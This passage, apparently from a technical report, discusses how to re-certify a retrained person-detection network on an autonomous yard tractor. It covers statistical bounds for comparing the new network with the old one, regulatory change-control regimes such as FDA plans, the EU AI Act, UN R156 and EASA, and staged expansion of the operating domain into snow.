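The applicant can avoid priors by running both networks on the same recordings. Whenever the new network misses a person, the old one either missed that person too or detected them. This gives a simple limit:

P(new network misses) ≤ P(old network misses) + P(new network misses and old network detects)

Suppose the applicant replays 10,000 representative encounters from service and finds nobody whom the old network detected and the new one misses. By the formula for failure-free tests, the rate of newly introduced misses is below 0.0003 with 95% confidence. If the original test established a limit of 0.001 for the old network, the total is:

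0.001 + 0.0003 = 0.0013

This is over the target of 0.001, even though the comparison found no fault. Each of the two limits also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the applicant can claim the total with only 90% confidence.

To meet the target with 95% confidence again, the applicant could aim to limit the old network's miss rate to 0.0007 and the rate of new misses to 0.0003, each with 97.5% confidence. The first limit would have required about 5,270 encounters without a miss, and the second would require about 12,300 comparisons without a new miss. Testing the new network directly requires only 2,995 fresh encounters without a miss, so the comparison looks like a poor choice. All figures are illustrative.

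Comparing the new network with the old one requires far fewer labels than testing the new one directly. In a direct test, someone has to find every person in the recordings, including those neither network detected. In the comparison, a reviewer mainly checks cases where the old network reported a person and the new one did not. There might be 20 of these in 10,000 recordings, and some will turn out to be pallets. The reviewer should also check a sample of the old network's other detections to confirm that most were people. An applicant who already has full and reliable labels should count the new network's misses instead.

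Small groups are a problem here too. If mechanics account for 500 of the 10,000 encounters, finding no new misses still leaves an addition of up to 0.006 for them, three times their whole allowance of one in 500. The additions also accumulate if the applicant compares each version with the one before it, so ten updates could add 0.003 to the limit. If the applicant instead compares each version with the last one that passed a full test, the addition is made only once.

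Replay also assumes that the new tractor would have met the same situations, which is true only if it behaves like the old one. Suppose the retrained network stops more often for shadows near the dock, and lorry drivers get used to walking in front of a stationary tractor, so that someone is in its path every five hours instead of every ten. The collision rate would double even if the miss rate stayed the same. The old recordings contain none of these extra encounters, because the old tractor did not cause them. The applicant can use replay to test perception, but only staged operation will show how people respond to the new version.

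### What regulators let an applicant change

Medical device regulators have the most developed rules for planned changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and generally requires a further submission when the maker changes it, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The maker can instead describe future changes in the first application, in a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new submission for each one.

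The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

The plan has to be narrow. In a 2024 draft for medical devices in general, the FDA asked for "only a few, specific modifications" that the maker can verify and validate, according to the law firm King & Spalding. An earlier draft, summarised by the consultancy RegDesk, required makers to specify whether each change would be automatic or involve a person. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

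Fibresolve, a system that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and they checked that the new version performed no worse than the original for subgroups of patients. The tractor's applicant would need to test each new version against both fixed targets and the previous version. Fixed targets alone would allow performance to decline slowly towards the limit, and small losses could add up if each version were only compared with the one before.

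Few makers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found that 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 72% of the plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the maker would notify users. Dabek and colleagues consider the low uptake a possible missed opportunity and think unidentified barriers explain it. Some makers may also not intend to retrain their models, and the figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

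Under a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. For the tractor, the Machinery Regulation matters more. The applicant must inform the notified body of any change to the approved type that may affect its conformity, and the body then decides whether to extend the certificate. The applicant and the body could agree on a plan for changes at the first approval. It might allow retraining with more pictures from the same yard, provided the retrained system passes a fixed test, but exclude a new camera, a higher speed and operation in snow.

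UN Regulation No. 156, adopted in 2020, covers software updates for road vehicles. The manufacturer needs a certified management system that records which software each vehicle has, checks that an update is compatible, and determines whether it affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. These rules help ensure that the right file reaches the right car, but they don't include a test of whether a retrained network performs well enough. The new UN regulation on automated driving gives authorities more to examine, because approval rests partly on a safety case, and a change to the driving software can undermine that case.

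European aviation law classifies changes to a certified design as minor or major. EASA approves major changes, while an approved design organisation can approve minor ones. Because Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper assumes the model stays frozen after approval, each retrained version counts as a change to the design. An applicant would find it hard to justify calling a change minor if it could affect how reliably the system detects other aircraft.

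| Rules | When a change needs a new decision | What they leave open for a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plans | When it falls outside the authorised plan | Each plan sets its own tests |
| EU AI Act | When it is substantial and the first assessment did not define it | How detailed the definition must be |
| EU machinery | When it may affect the approved type's conformity | What evidence the notified body should accept |
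| UN Regulation No. 156 | When it affects an approved vehicle system | Whether the new model is good enough |
| EU aviation | When it is major | How to show that a retrained model's effect is minor |

### Widening the ODD in stages

Suppose the applicant now wants the tractor to work in snow. The network has not changed, so it is tempting to test only whether it still detects people. But on packed snow the tractor might brake at 1 m/s² instead of 2. From 15 km/h it would need this distance to stop:

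4.17 × 0.3 + 4.17² / (2 × 1) ≈ 9.9 m

The network's contract allows it to detect a person as late as 6 metres away, so the tractor could hit someone even if the network detected them as the contract requires. At 7 km/h the stopping distance falls to 2.5 metres, which is within the scanner's zone, so the scanner could detect the person in time if it works in falling snow.

Collecting enough evidence is a separate problem, because a tractor that works in snow for 200 hours a year and encounters one person every ten hours would take about 150 years to encounter 2,995 people in snow (all figures are illustrative). The applicant would therefore have to stage most encounters. It could start by running the tractor at 7 km/h with an attendant walking beside it, and ask to raise the speed or reduce supervision only after the results met a limit agreed in advance.

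Ship designers face a similar task. In *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) expect that for some time most autonomous vessels will switch between autonomous operation and remote or direct control, sometimes within a single voyage. They therefore call for incremental assurance and a gradual expansion of the risks a vessel may take on.

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, would make such expansion the normal form of approval. Instead of passing a fixed set of tests once, a system would have a list of permitted pairs of use and context, which the certifier revises as evidence arrives. They divide testing into three stages:

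- *Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or on a model, while changes to the design are still cheap.
- *Transitional testing* puts the system into difficult real conditions under close control, to find out where it fails.
- *Confirmatory testing* allows ordinary use within the permitted pairs, with monitoring that the certifier can relax over time.

A system can move back a stage as well as forward. For example, a delivery drone that loses its radio connection has to land wherever it is, and it might land on a delivery robot. Concrete buildings weaken the signal, so the drone may be acceptable in a suburb before it is acceptable in a city. Designers could make it acceptable in the city too by having it land on roofs. They can compare such options before building anything by using a mathematical model with adjustable probabilities of losing the connection.

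Bakirtzis and colleagues compare this with the FDA's approval of drugs, first for limited uses under careful oversight and later for broader ones. The comparison supports the general idea, but a drug's molecule stays the same between trials, while a developer may retrain a network several times. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) recommends dynamic certification for robots and other embodied AI because their reliability varies so much with the setting, and adds that this approach leaves a record of past decisions. But every new pair gives the applicant another chance to press for a favourable decision, so the certifier needs fixed criteria for narrowing the list as well as for extending it.

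For a system already approved for one pair, *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) suggests documenting and testing only the parameters that changed, and running *regression tests* to check that the changes have not broken earlier guarantees. This works for the snow, where the applicant can list what changed. After retraining, any of the network's weights may have changed, and a list of the changed parameters does not show which people the network now misses.

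No accepted rule determines how much of the old evidence can be reused for a retrained network. The number of changed weights is a poor guide. The experiments with pruned networks showed this even when the aim was only to save time on proofs. A useful rule would need a measure of the difference between two networks that an applicant can calculate, and a proof or long record showing that a small difference limits how many more people the network misses, including in scenes that nobody has recorded. Without such a rule, the cautious approach for the tractor is to keep the evidence about the brakes, the yard and the labels, and to test each retrained network as if it were new.
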